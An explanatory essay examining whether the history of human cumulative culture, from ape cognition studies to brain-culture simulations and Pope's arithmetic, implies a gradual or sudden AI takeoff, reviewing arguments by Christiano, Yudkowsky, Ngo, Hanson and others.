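# Human cultural accumulation as a guide to the shape of AI takeoff

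## What cumulative culture is and why it enters the debate about AI takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Some researchers expect a sudden break from the earlier trend, and others expect a steep rise that could have been predicted from it. Both sides argue from a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to judge a new one, and they have drawn mostly on the evolution of the human brain and the history of ordinary technology. Human culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on to one another, is a less common choice. It has something in common with both brain evolution and technology, and people on each side of the debate have appealed to it.

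### Speed and continuity

Progress is *continuous* when earlier trends on some stated measure would have predicted it. Continuous progress can still be very fast. If a test score has doubled every year and now stands at 100, four more years on the same trend will bring it to 1,600. If the score has instead risen by one point a year to 100, and a new system scores 115, the gain is only 15 percent, but it amounts to fifteen years of progress in one step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) measures discontinuities this way, by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. By that measure, the best chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007.

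Nearly all the forecasts in dispute are fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden step. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that separates the two shapes, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it at length. Christiano expects a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, against the 3 percent he takes as normal, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a sudden takeoff since the 2000s, expects growth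 to stay near 5 percent until an AI ends the world almost at once.

### Two reference classes that disagree

The best-known argument for a sudden takeoff starts from human origins. In AI Impacts' version, humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than other hominids, the family that includes the great apes, yet little evolutionary time separates them. Evolution therefore seems to have produced a discontinuity somewhere on the way to human-level intelligence, and AI research might do the same. This version leaves open whether intelligence itself jumped or only the returns to intelligence, meaning what a given amount of intelligence lets its owner achieve.

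In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. They explain the gap in achievement between the two species as a threshold effect, like the one in nuclear fission. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out; if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. A little extra uranium makes the difference, and the physics is the same in both cases. They add that a three- or fourfold increase in size is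 a small step for AI developers. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, a thousandfold increase in four years.

Besides the anatomical evidence, the inference assumes that a small change produced whatever separates people from chimpanzees, and that AI developers search among possible designs in a way similar enough to natural selection that they will come across a comparable change. Both assumptions are uncertain. AI Impacts finds the argument unconvincing, partly because natural selection does not appear to have favoured the activities at which humans excel. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know what carried our ancestors over the threshold, though they list the ability to communicate as one candidate.

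The history of ordinary technology suggests a different default, in which large jumps are rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends and found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous course. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to roughly twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one jump of more than a century, which Grace treats as an upper bound because the team had looked where it expected jumps. Over the years that the trends cover, the rate was about one large jump per trend per thousand years.

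The jumps were also more common in some kinds of trend than in others. In the full tally by AI Impacts (2015), last updated in 2021, 11 of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had a discontinuity of a century or more, while none of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had one. Six is a small number, but the pattern fits the idea that people make steady progress on what they are trying hardest to improve.

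*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that cautiously favors the continuous view, offers a reason why technology should usually improve gradually. Most inventions combine many smaller ones and work tolerably with a few of them missing, so if engineers can do something well in a year, they can usually do it slightly less well a little sooner. Guns, for example, began as worse weapons than crossbows and gradually overtook them. The essay describes two kinds of exception. Sometimes nothing works until every piece is in place, as with a fission bomb, and sometimes so few people are trying that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did. Anyone who thinks AI will jump has to explain which of these it resembles, and the second is hard to reconcile with the money now going into AI.

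### Cumulative culture

One of AI Impacts' doubts about the chimpanzee argument is that humans may owe their success less to superior individual intelligence than to superior group intelligence, through innovations such as language. Anthropologists have written extensively about this possibility. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) opens with an 1854 expedition in which Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the indigenous Cuna. The men were experienced on the frontier, well supplied and willing to cooperate. But when their fishhook broke they could not make another, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the rest. The Cuna had the same kind of brain as Strain's men and had prospered in that forest for at least centuries.

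Strain's men lacked knowledge that nobody could have worked out in the time they had. Cassava, a starchy root and a staple food across the tropics, illustrates the difficulty because it can cause cyanide poisoning unless people process it first. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduces an interview with Henrich by asking how anyone could discover the ten steps of the process by trial and error alone. Even if a cook could only do or skip each step, there would be 1,024 possible procedures, without counting differences in the order or length of the steps. And if the illness comes on slowly, a cook who skips a step and feels well the next morning may think the change is an improvement.

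Working this out alone would be *asocial learning*, which is learning by one's own trial, error and reasoning. *Social learning* is learning from others by imitation, teaching or language. A cook who copies a procedure that mostly works needs to change only one thing to improve it. If the neighbours then copy whichever households stay healthy, a good change spreads, and the next generation starts from there. Researchers call this retention of improvements the *ratchet*, because later learners do not slip back to the beginning. Over many generations, it produces *cumulative cultural evolution*, a build-up of knowledge and techniques that no individual could have worked out alone.

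*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* reviews how researchers use the term and sets out four minimum conditions for it. Someone changes a behaviour or its product, typically through asocial learning (learning without input from others). Others then pick up the change through social learning, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. The review also warns against treating cumulative culture as a single dividing line between humans and other animals, since its various forms may depend on different mental abilities.

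How far cumulative culture can develop a technique depends on how accurately people copy it. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, an average of ten people in a chain will hold it before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 percent, the average is twenty. The average is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct copy, so it climbs steeply as *p* nears one. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses this doubling from ten to twenty to suggest that a modest gain in copying accuracy could have made culture abruptly more useful. The formula describes only a single skill, however, and Ngo grants that the argument is not conclusive.

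Culture is plausibly a hybrid of evolution and engineering. As in biological evolution, variants appear, some spread, and the survivors pass to the next generation, often with nobody knowing why they work. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. Henrich reports that when researchers asked people about the ash, they said it was just their custom. As in engineering, people also change things on purpose, and they choose whom to copy by signs of skill and success. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a historical drift from random variation to tinkering and then to engineering, aided by language, writing and diagrams. Culture also creates well-adapted tools much more rapidly than genetic evolution does, according to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich in *The cultural evolution of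 technology*. None of these writers proposes culture as an intermediate reference class for AI. Using it that way is an inference from their description of the process, and it holds only to the extent that AI development resembles the way people learn from one another.

Cumulative culture interests forecasters for two reasons. First, accumulation may speed up, since new techniques often recombine old ones and a larger stock leaves more to recombine. Book production offers suggestive evidence. In AI Impacts' data, the number of books produced per century doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Second, Henrich holds that larger and better-connected populations accumulate culture faster and can sustain more complex technologies. He and Michael Muthukrishna call a population of linked learners a *collective brain* and treat it as the unit that innovates.

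### Which measure, and over how long

The human rise was fast compared with the history of animal life, but people in most generations would not have noticed a takeoff. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees a few million years ago, while animals have existed for more than half a billion years. Yet a single million years holds about 40,000 human generations, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that brains in our lineage grew slightly bigger and slightly better, one step at a time. Henrich puts the start of cumulative culture well over a million years ago, but according to Boyd and colleagues, human artifacts were until recently not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning.

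Even the recent part of the record can be read in two ways. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a curve of *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate rises with the level reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that this growth can be called continuous, because a single curve covers it, or discontinuous, because on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution came suddenly and without warning.

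Single machines raise the same difficulty. Grace found that the steamship Great Eastern of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time if one extends earlier ship sizes exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola. When Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the record liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until a plane had the range to get across. Yudkowsky concludes that some step of any process is continuous on some level, and that people may experience discontinuous changes anyway. That is fair, and it is a reason to settle on the measure and the timescale before arguing about the shape.

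The right timescale for AI depends on what caused the rise in human abilities. If a small genetic change caused it, the equivalent for AI is a small change in a system's design, and evolutionary time is the right comparison. If long cultural accumulation caused it, the right comparison is with history. The pace of takeoff would then depend on how quickly AI systems could go through a similar accumulation, or whether they need to, given that they train on what people have already written down.

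Writers who take the cultural account seriously have drawn three different conclusions about AI. Some hold that culture explains most of the human leap, so AI need not make one, because it learns from human culture from the start. Others hold that the capacity for culture was itself a leap, which AI could repeat by gaining some missing ability that lets it use an *overhang*, a stock of previously unused knowledge or computing power. A third group expects AI to grow as a society of learners, at a pace that depends on how many agents there are and how well they build on one another's work.

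## The view that culture explains the human leap, so AI need not leap

Writers who hold this view agree that humans pulled away from other apes quickly, but they attribute the speed to two conditions that they think AI development doesn't share. In 2018, Paul Christiano argued that natural selection had done little to favor the abilities that culture requires. In 2023, Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, argued that almost everything an animal learned died with it until people began to pass on their knowledge. Pope's argument also depends on the psychological claim that people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they learn from one another, and the best-known test of that claim dates from 2007.

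### What natural selection favored

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a slightly worse version to come before any extremely capable AI, as usually happens in engineering. Even that version would transform the economy. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because their brains are so similar to human brains but have had so little effect on the world.

Christiano answers that chimpanzees were never under much selection pressure to be good at the things that made humans powerful. Ngo, who named this the changing selection pressures argument in 2020, quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A chimpanzee's reproduction depends very little on technology, science or accumulated shared knowledge. Since selection had not been improving those abilities, a few simple changes might improve them a great deal. The payoff to a skill can also shift as a species and its surroundings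 change, so selection can soon strongly favor an ability it did not favor before.

Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection was not heading toward the human way of life all along, even though it turned out to be very good for reproduction. Selection cannot favor skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual who passes knowledge to the next generation barely benefits, even if the group benefits greatly.

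AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. Christiano grants that the target often shifts within a single training run, as the procedure adjusts the model step by step, but he sees no equivalent shift across the whole field. If developers always select for usefulness, usefulness should improve steadily, while qualities that nobody is trying to improve may still jump. The AI Impacts tally fits this, since product features often jumped but the six measures of how well a product did its main job never did.

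The argument depends on what the search rewards, and very little on how clever the search is. Someone who has cycled for years and then takes up running will improve abruptly at running, even though their general fitness has risen smoothly. On Christiano's account, human culture likewise improved abruptly once evolution began selecting for it.

This weakens the evidence for a jump but provides no evidence against one, so the case for steady progress still has to come from the history of technology. Yudkowsky objects that, whatever selection was favoring, the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, because a modest change to an ape brain produced abilities in many fields that no ancestor had ever faced. But Christiano's account also predicts large gains from small changes wherever selection has not been at work, so the observation alone does not decide between the two views.

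### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If the neglected ability was culture in particular, people should differ from other apes mostly in how they learn from one another. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, with a bigger brain improving memory, learning and planning alike. Under the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, humans evolved special skills for living in a cultural group, such as learning from others and working out what they intend, and children use those skills to acquire most of their other skills.

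If general intelligence separates humans from apes, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should match apes on problems about objects and beat them on problems about other individuals.

The team tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant was given 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two quantities was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social. In the social learning task, for example, an experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the participant then tried it.

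| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Without the social learning scale, which had only three trials per participant, the social gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. Still, the children scored 86 percent on that scale and the chimpanzees 10 percent, which is hard to dismiss as noise, and social learning is the skill that matters most to the cultural account.

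The results on physical tasks are harder to interpret. Guessing could succeed on 90 percent of those tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing tends to make unequal groups look alike. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Chimpanzees did far better than children at using a stick to reach a reward (74 percent against 23), while children did better at the three causal tasks in which they had to judge before acting. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human ability may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

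Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and mostly much further along in their development than the toddlers. Defenders of the cultural view attribute most of children's later advantage to what they learn from others, but some of it could equally come from the continued growth of a much larger brain. Testing children at two and a half cannot separate these explanations.

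Other researchers dispute the comparison between apes and children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* reviews representative studies and reports that all of them tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, and that the groups also differed in preparation, sampling and age. In the 2007 experiment, some apes faced the experimenter through mesh, while all the children had a clear window. Herrmann's team had already addressed a related worry, that apes relate badly to human testers. They found that the children were shyer than the apes and that an ape's boldness did not predict its social scores.

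Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reported a similar result in birds. If animals with much smaller brains score like chimpanzees, the battery may be a poor measure of general intelligence, and a tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weaker evidence than it seems that the two have similar general intelligence.

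The cultural hypothesis has support beyond this experiment. Strain's starving party in Panama had adult human brains and lacked only what the Cuna knew. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, criticize the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that innovation comes from individuals' innate processing power. Such evidence supports the claim that culture is necessary for human achievement, but it doesn't show that a chimpanzee's brain would have been enough if chimpanzees had been better at copying.

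### Small changes and a threshold

In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist takes the cultural account as settled. He says that learning by watching requires close observation, an ability to map another person's movements onto one's own, and enough control of the hands to carry them out. He sees the human version of each ability as a modest improvement on what chimpanzees can do. He suggests that speech may have needed little more than a mouth that controls sounds more precisely. He also thinks human and chimpanzee brains have the same overall architecture.

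Hanson uses this to defend a broader claim about how "lumpy" innovation is. Progress in a field is lumpy if one discovery supplies most of the value and smooth if thousands of small ones do. Citations to academic papers, a rough measure of how much each idea mattered, are distributed the same way in every field, and the few most cited papers account for a small share of the total. The best locomotives also improved with some jumps, but these were small compared with the overall gain. Hanson expects intelligence to resemble these cases, because most useful tools are specialized and a capable mind probably contains a great many of them.

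People would get less warning of human-level AI if progress came in one big lump than if it came in many small steps. Suppose the average wait were 200 years. If human-level AI arrived in a single lump at an unpredictable moment, the chance of it arriving in any given year would be about one in 200, and nobody would know beforehand that it was close. If it required thousands of small steps, the date would fall much closer to the average, and people could track progress towards it.

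Hanson thought AI was at least a century away. His estimate combined the view that AI would advance in small steps with a judgment that researchers still had most of the way to go. The rapid progress since 2019 is strong evidence against that judgment, but weaker evidence against the view about step size, since many small steps can also come quickly.

Hanson's account of human origins contains a tension. He says that modest improvements carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which cultural evolution allowed humans to take off. A reader who expects AI to leap could accept all of this, since Yudkowsky and Soares also describe small causes with a very large effect. Hanson avoids their conclusion mainly because he thinks the threshold was for culture, and that AI systems don't need to cross it again.

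### Why AI might already be past the threshold

Some defenders of the cultural view reach the same conclusion by distinguishing the ability to invent from the ability to absorb others' inventions. If humans dominate because they became able to invent, a small change in brain design may have produced that ability, and an AI could acquire it just as suddenly. But if the reason is that humans absorb culture well, the important step was from absorbing none to absorbing some. Language models have already taken that step, and what remains is to absorb more culture more accurately.

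The two abilities are hard to separate in practice. People invent using concepts, notation and habits of argument that they learned from others. A child raised without any of these would be damaged, so the child's abilities would not show what the unaided human mind can do.

The inference about language models does not require culture and the ability to learn it to be perfectly separable. Early humans had little culture to learn from, so being good at learning it brought little advantage, and because few people were good at it, little culture accumulated. Once both began to grow, each made the other more useful. Language models, by contrast, started with a vast stock of human writing, and even a weak model benefited from becoming slightly better at using it. Developers rewarded each improvement, while the stock grew slowly by comparison. On this account, a model's skill at using culture rises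 gradually, with no point at which skill and culture suddenly grow together. The argument holds only while the stock stays roughly fixed, until AI systems themselves add substantially to it.

### Pope's arithmetic

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, quantifies the human side of the comparison. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's abilities across many fields at once, while the methods for keeping it aligned with human wishes stop working. People who expect such a turn often cite evolution, which worked slowly for ages and then produced a brain whose own learning far outpaced it.

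Pope asks what happens to learning in each generation. Animals learn throughout their lives, and then they die and the learning is lost, apart from a slight change in which genes are common. Humans also die, but they first pass on a fraction of what they learned. To estimate what that is worth, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates × about 630 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

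By this count, evolution makes one update in the same period. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, about 120,000 updates remain, so culture evolves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The inputs are guesses, and an update to a brain is not obviously the same kind of thing as an update to a gene pool. Much of what people pass on is also old knowledge, which keeps the stock from shrinking but doesn't add to it. The conclusion would still hold if the estimate were far off, though. If only one part in 10 million of what people pass on were new, culture would still be about 120 times faster than genes. The two rates would be equal only at around one part in a billion.

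The timing is a harder problem for Pope. Cumulative culture is well over a million years old, and if it ran so much faster than genes from the start, it is odd that its products changed so slowly for most of that time. Perhaps people at first retained only a tiny fraction of what they learned. A commenter on the post similarly asked why there was a second jump once enough modern humans lived together. Jan Kulveit's reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, suggests that ancestral humans may already have had ways around the genetic bottleneck.

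Pope's argument matters for AI mainly because of how it explains the abruptness of the human change. For hundreds of millions of years, animals had performed billions of learning steps per generation and then lost the results. This was an overhang that the first species able to preserve its learning could suddenly exploit.

Pope sees nothing of that size in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large run and keep the resulting model, rather than training millions of tiny models and keeping only a slight adjustment to the design. OpenAI, for instance, could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it did not need vast numbers of full-sized trials. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune the design as it did for the final run.

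Developers usually train each new model from scratch, so the discarded work might be an overhang. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models in the series together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one. Reusing all that work would help, but by nowhere near a factor of 100,000.

The comparison covers training but not deployment. A company may run a very large number of copies of one model, each working on problems for a user, and much of what a copy works out is lost when its session ends. In this respect, deployed copies resemble Pope's animals more than models in training do. How large a resource this lost work is depends on how much of it is new and worth keeping, and Pope's figures are not enough to determine that.

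Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems could contribute to AI research, producing a feedback loop in which progress speeds up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of people. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running a rapid cycle of biological experiments and analysis. The first route has no precedent in human evolution, because people have not been able to redesign their own brains. The second resembles culture, and Pope considers it riskier, since data shapes a model's values more than its architecture does.

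In both cases Pope expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Pope also expects narrower gains. Humans became good at many things by finding new things to learn from in many fields, which took work in each, and an AI that refines its existing data will eventually need new observations to keep improving.

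### Will developers aim at the right thing?

Christiano's argument needs two claims to be true, and Ngo estimates the probability of each in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives roughly 50 percent to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15 percent, though Ngo doesn't multiply the estimates. He reports only a small shift toward very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and leave out most of what matters.

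The first figure depends on why no other species has advanced culture. Ngo puts 45 percent on Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favor it. One obstacle is that language needs listeners as well as speakers, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. But many animals evolved altruistic behavior despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among kin, so if early culture was useful, it is puzzling that it did not evolve the same way. Ngo puts 40 percent on the possibility that cultural skills are of little use to an animal without near-human abilities in other respects, and 15 percent on the possibility that they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. In either of these cases, culture becomes much more valuable or attainable once other abilities are in place, and AI might then show a similar jump even if its developers had been aiming at usefulness throughout.

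On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers overlook things too. For example, the field of AI dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

An overlooked idea is a bigger problem for a forecast of smooth progress if computing power grows before researchers find the idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing methods can make good use of only 100 units of computing and that a new idea removes the limit. The usable amount doubles if researchers find the idea when 200 units are available, but grows a hundredfold if they find it when 10,000 are available. Ngo calls ideas and computing complements in such a case, and thinks the field has probably moved toward this situation. If more computing could instead make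 up for missing ideas, its steady growth would make progress smoother.

Ngo's most distinctive worry is that developers may be unable to specify what they want. A neural network's abilities come from training on the tasks and rewards that developers provide, and nobody designs them directly. If usefulness is hard to measure, developers will reward measurable tasks that seem to require intelligence and hope that the skills carry over, as Ngo says happened with GPT-3. Developers would then be more like natural selection than Christiano supposes, and general ability would arrive as a by-product, possibly all at once. Ngo calls this "capabilities misspecification".

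Ngo qualifies the argument in a footnote, noting that an animal must be competent at everything it needs to survive, while an AI can be valuable with large gaps in its abilities because people fill them. That should make economic usefulness grow more evenly than the underlying abilities do. The amount of money and the number of researchers now in AI also make it less likely that a simple, powerful idea will go unnoticed for decades. Neither point rules out misspecification, since many researchers can train their systems on the same easily measured tasks.

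### When AI systems add to the stock

The argument about language models assumed that the body of human knowledge would stay roughly fixed until AI systems contributed substantially to it, and they now have. During 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that human researchers had failed to prove for decades, and contributed to discoveries in other sciences. Later models can learn from those results just as they learn from human ones.

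The argument still holds as an account of how AI reached its present abilities, because models drew on human culture from the start and nothing in their history resembles a species discovering how to learn from others. But it has lost its main premise as a forecast. If AI systems are adding to the stock of knowledge, the two-way growth that defenders of the view confined to early humans can begin again, with better AI producing knowledge that is used to build still better AI.

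Pope's argument is weakened less, because it never depended on a fixed stock and Pope explicitly allowed for feedback from AI research. Without an overhang as large as the human one, such feedback could make progress much faster with no single moment when the rate rises a hundred-thousandfold. The results of 2026 cannot show whether that is happening. A theorem goes from unproved to proved in one step however gradually the prover improved, so a run of famous proofs within a year is compatible with either gradual or sudden improvement.

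Mathematics is also the field where the limit Pope expects on self-generated data matters least, because a proof needs no new measurements. In biology or materials science, an AI system has to wait for experiments, so how fast AI can add to human knowledge will probably vary a great deal between fields.

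## The view that culture was itself a leap that AI could repeat

If culture explains the human leap, we still need to explain why culture took off in only one species. Christiano and Pope think AI has no need to repeat that event, but other writers suspect it could happen again. In their view, our ancestors had most of what they needed for a long time but changed little until some last ingredient arrived, and then their abilities grew quickly. AI systems might be in a similar position, either because they still lack one kind of learning or because they make poor use of the human knowledge they already have.

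### A simulation of brains and culture

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, including Henrich (2018), built a computer simulation of how such a change could begin in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. In the simulation, a bigger brain can hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive and breed, but it also uses more energy, takes longer to develop and makes birth harder.

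The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals, which have tiny brains, know nothing and learn only on their own. Each generation begins with births. Groups that know more can support more members, and animals that know more tend to have more offspring. The young inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to copy others, with occasional small mutations.

Next, the young animals learn, either alone or by copying a parent. One that learns alone acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what its brain can hold. If the fraction is 0.5, a brain of size 50 acquires about 25 units of knowledge. One that copies acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what its parent knows, so if copying is 90 percent faithful and the parent has 40 units, the offspring gets about 36. Results vary around these averages, and a copier sometimes ends up knowing more than its parent. In a second round, animals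 may try again alone or copy a knowledgeable adult outside the family, and they keep the result only if it is better. No animal can know more than its brain can hold.

A tenth of the animals then move to another group, taking their knowledge with them. Finally, some die before they can breed. For an animal with brain size *b* and knowledge *a*, the chance of dying is

(*b*² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

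where λ (lambda) measures how much knowledge helps survival in that environment. An empty brain of size 50 brings a 25 percent chance of death, and an empty brain of size 100 is always fatal. Filling the brain lowers the risk. If λ is 1, an animal with a full brain of size 50 has about a 9 percent chance of dying.

### When growth runs away

The researchers ran each combination of settings for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Under most settings, the animals were still learning mainly alone at the end. Under a few, increases in knowledge and brain size reinforced each other. When a group has plenty of knowledge, copying is worthwhile, so selection favors good copiers and brains with room for what they copy. These animals preserve more knowledge and sometimes improve on it. The larger stock of knowledge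 supports a larger group, which leaves even more to copy. The researchers counted a population as having cumulative culture when an animal with an average brain had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

Copying fidelity mattered most. When the simulation began with a population of copiers, growth became runaway under a wide range of settings once fidelity passed 85 percent. When it began with animals that learned alone, which the researchers consider more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 100 percent. They deliberately handicapped copying by making copiers risk missing the second round of learning, so the true requirement may be less extreme.

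Copiers also need something worth copying. In runs where everyone copied and nobody yet knew anything, animals that learned alone soon took over, and copying became advantageous again only after they had built up some knowledge. Brains then shrank for a while, because copiers could rely on what others had worked out, before growing again. But if animals were too good at learning alone, copying had difficulty spreading at all. Large brains also required a rich environment, where a little knowledge greatly improved survival.

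The last condition is that the most knowledgeable animals have only slightly more young than the rest. Runaway growth was most common in that case. If they had far more, selection quickly produced big-brained animals that learned alone, which is the fastest way to gain knowledge when there is little to copy. The population then lost the variation in copying that it would have needed later. Henrich has speculated that life on the ground helped our ancestors meet several of these conditions at once by freeing their hands for tools, making other people easier to watch, and pushing them into larger groups for safety. In those groups, he suggests, many males did better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival.

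The simulated species resemble real ones in some respects. Among those that relied mainly on copying, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates, even though no rule in the simulation ties the two together directly. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) used a separate simulation and also found that brains and culture could promote each other's growth in a social species. These models show that the process could work, but they don't show that humans evolved this way.

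The 2018 simulation also kept copying fidelity fixed within each run, so no simulated population ever crossed the 85 percent threshold. The result implies that two species with slightly different fidelity could end up very far apart after millions of years. It doesn't show how quickly one species would change if its copying improved, and Muthukrishna and colleagues list a version in which fidelity can evolve as future work.

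### From the simulation to AI

In 2019, a contributor to the online debate about takeoff used this model to defend the argument from human origins. Christiano had objected that natural selection was not optimizing for culture, whereas AI developers optimize for usefulness all along. In the simulation, however, selection favors useful knowledge in every generation and runaway growth can still occur, so steady pressure toward one goal does not guarantee steady progress.

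This is a good reply, though it supports part of Christiano's argument. Selection in the model always favors knowledge, but it favors copying only when there is enough to copy. That is the kind of shift in payoffs that Christiano described. In the simulation, the animals can cause the shift themselves by learning. AI developers who reward the same result year after year could likewise find that a useless technique suddenly becomes useful.

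The 2019 forecast follows the order of events in the simulation. Researchers would first build systems that learn reasonably well by themselves, then let them build on one another's results, perhaps by imitation or by transferring what one model has learned to another. The contributor thought that AI was stuck at the first stage and that its intelligence would increase very quickly once it reached the second. A variant draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people may assemble their skill at social learning from more general abilities such as attention and working memory. If so, social learning might appear in AI once those abilities were good enough, without a separate invention.

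The alignment researcher Rohin Shah found the account reasonably compelling and became slightly more inclined to expect a jump. AI then developed in the opposite order. Language models started by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and were at first poor at learning alone. A commenter on Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* explained the gap by comparing language models with mathematicians, who would know more mathematics after a month locked in a building with pens and paper, and with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which got better the longer it trained. Nobody at the time knew how to make a language model keep improving in that way.

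Developers have since trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show how far models can now go beyond what people have written. Models therefore learned to copy before they learned to solve problems alone, which is the order that Muthukrishna and colleagues thought less realistic for animals. This order was possible because human writing gave the models something to copy from the start. If a jump is still to come this way, it should come as models become good at learning alone. Developers have been adding that ability in stages, beginning with tasks that are easy to check, which probably makes the transition more gradual than the 2019 argument implies.

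### Did culture need more capacity, or the right idea?

Pope's estimate that culture runs about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution supports the opposite conclusion, that AI has no comparable gain left to make. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that this use of history is unusual because Pope does not claim that the human case favors either side, only that we understand the human jump well enough to set it aside. Kulveit denies that we understand it.

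Kulveit's main objection is that animals did not lose everything they learned when they died. Parents teach, and the young imitate them. Mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit emphasizes mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10 percent of neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons. If so much brain tissue was already available for imitation, and passing on more learning would have been so valuable, it is odd that no species did so sooner.

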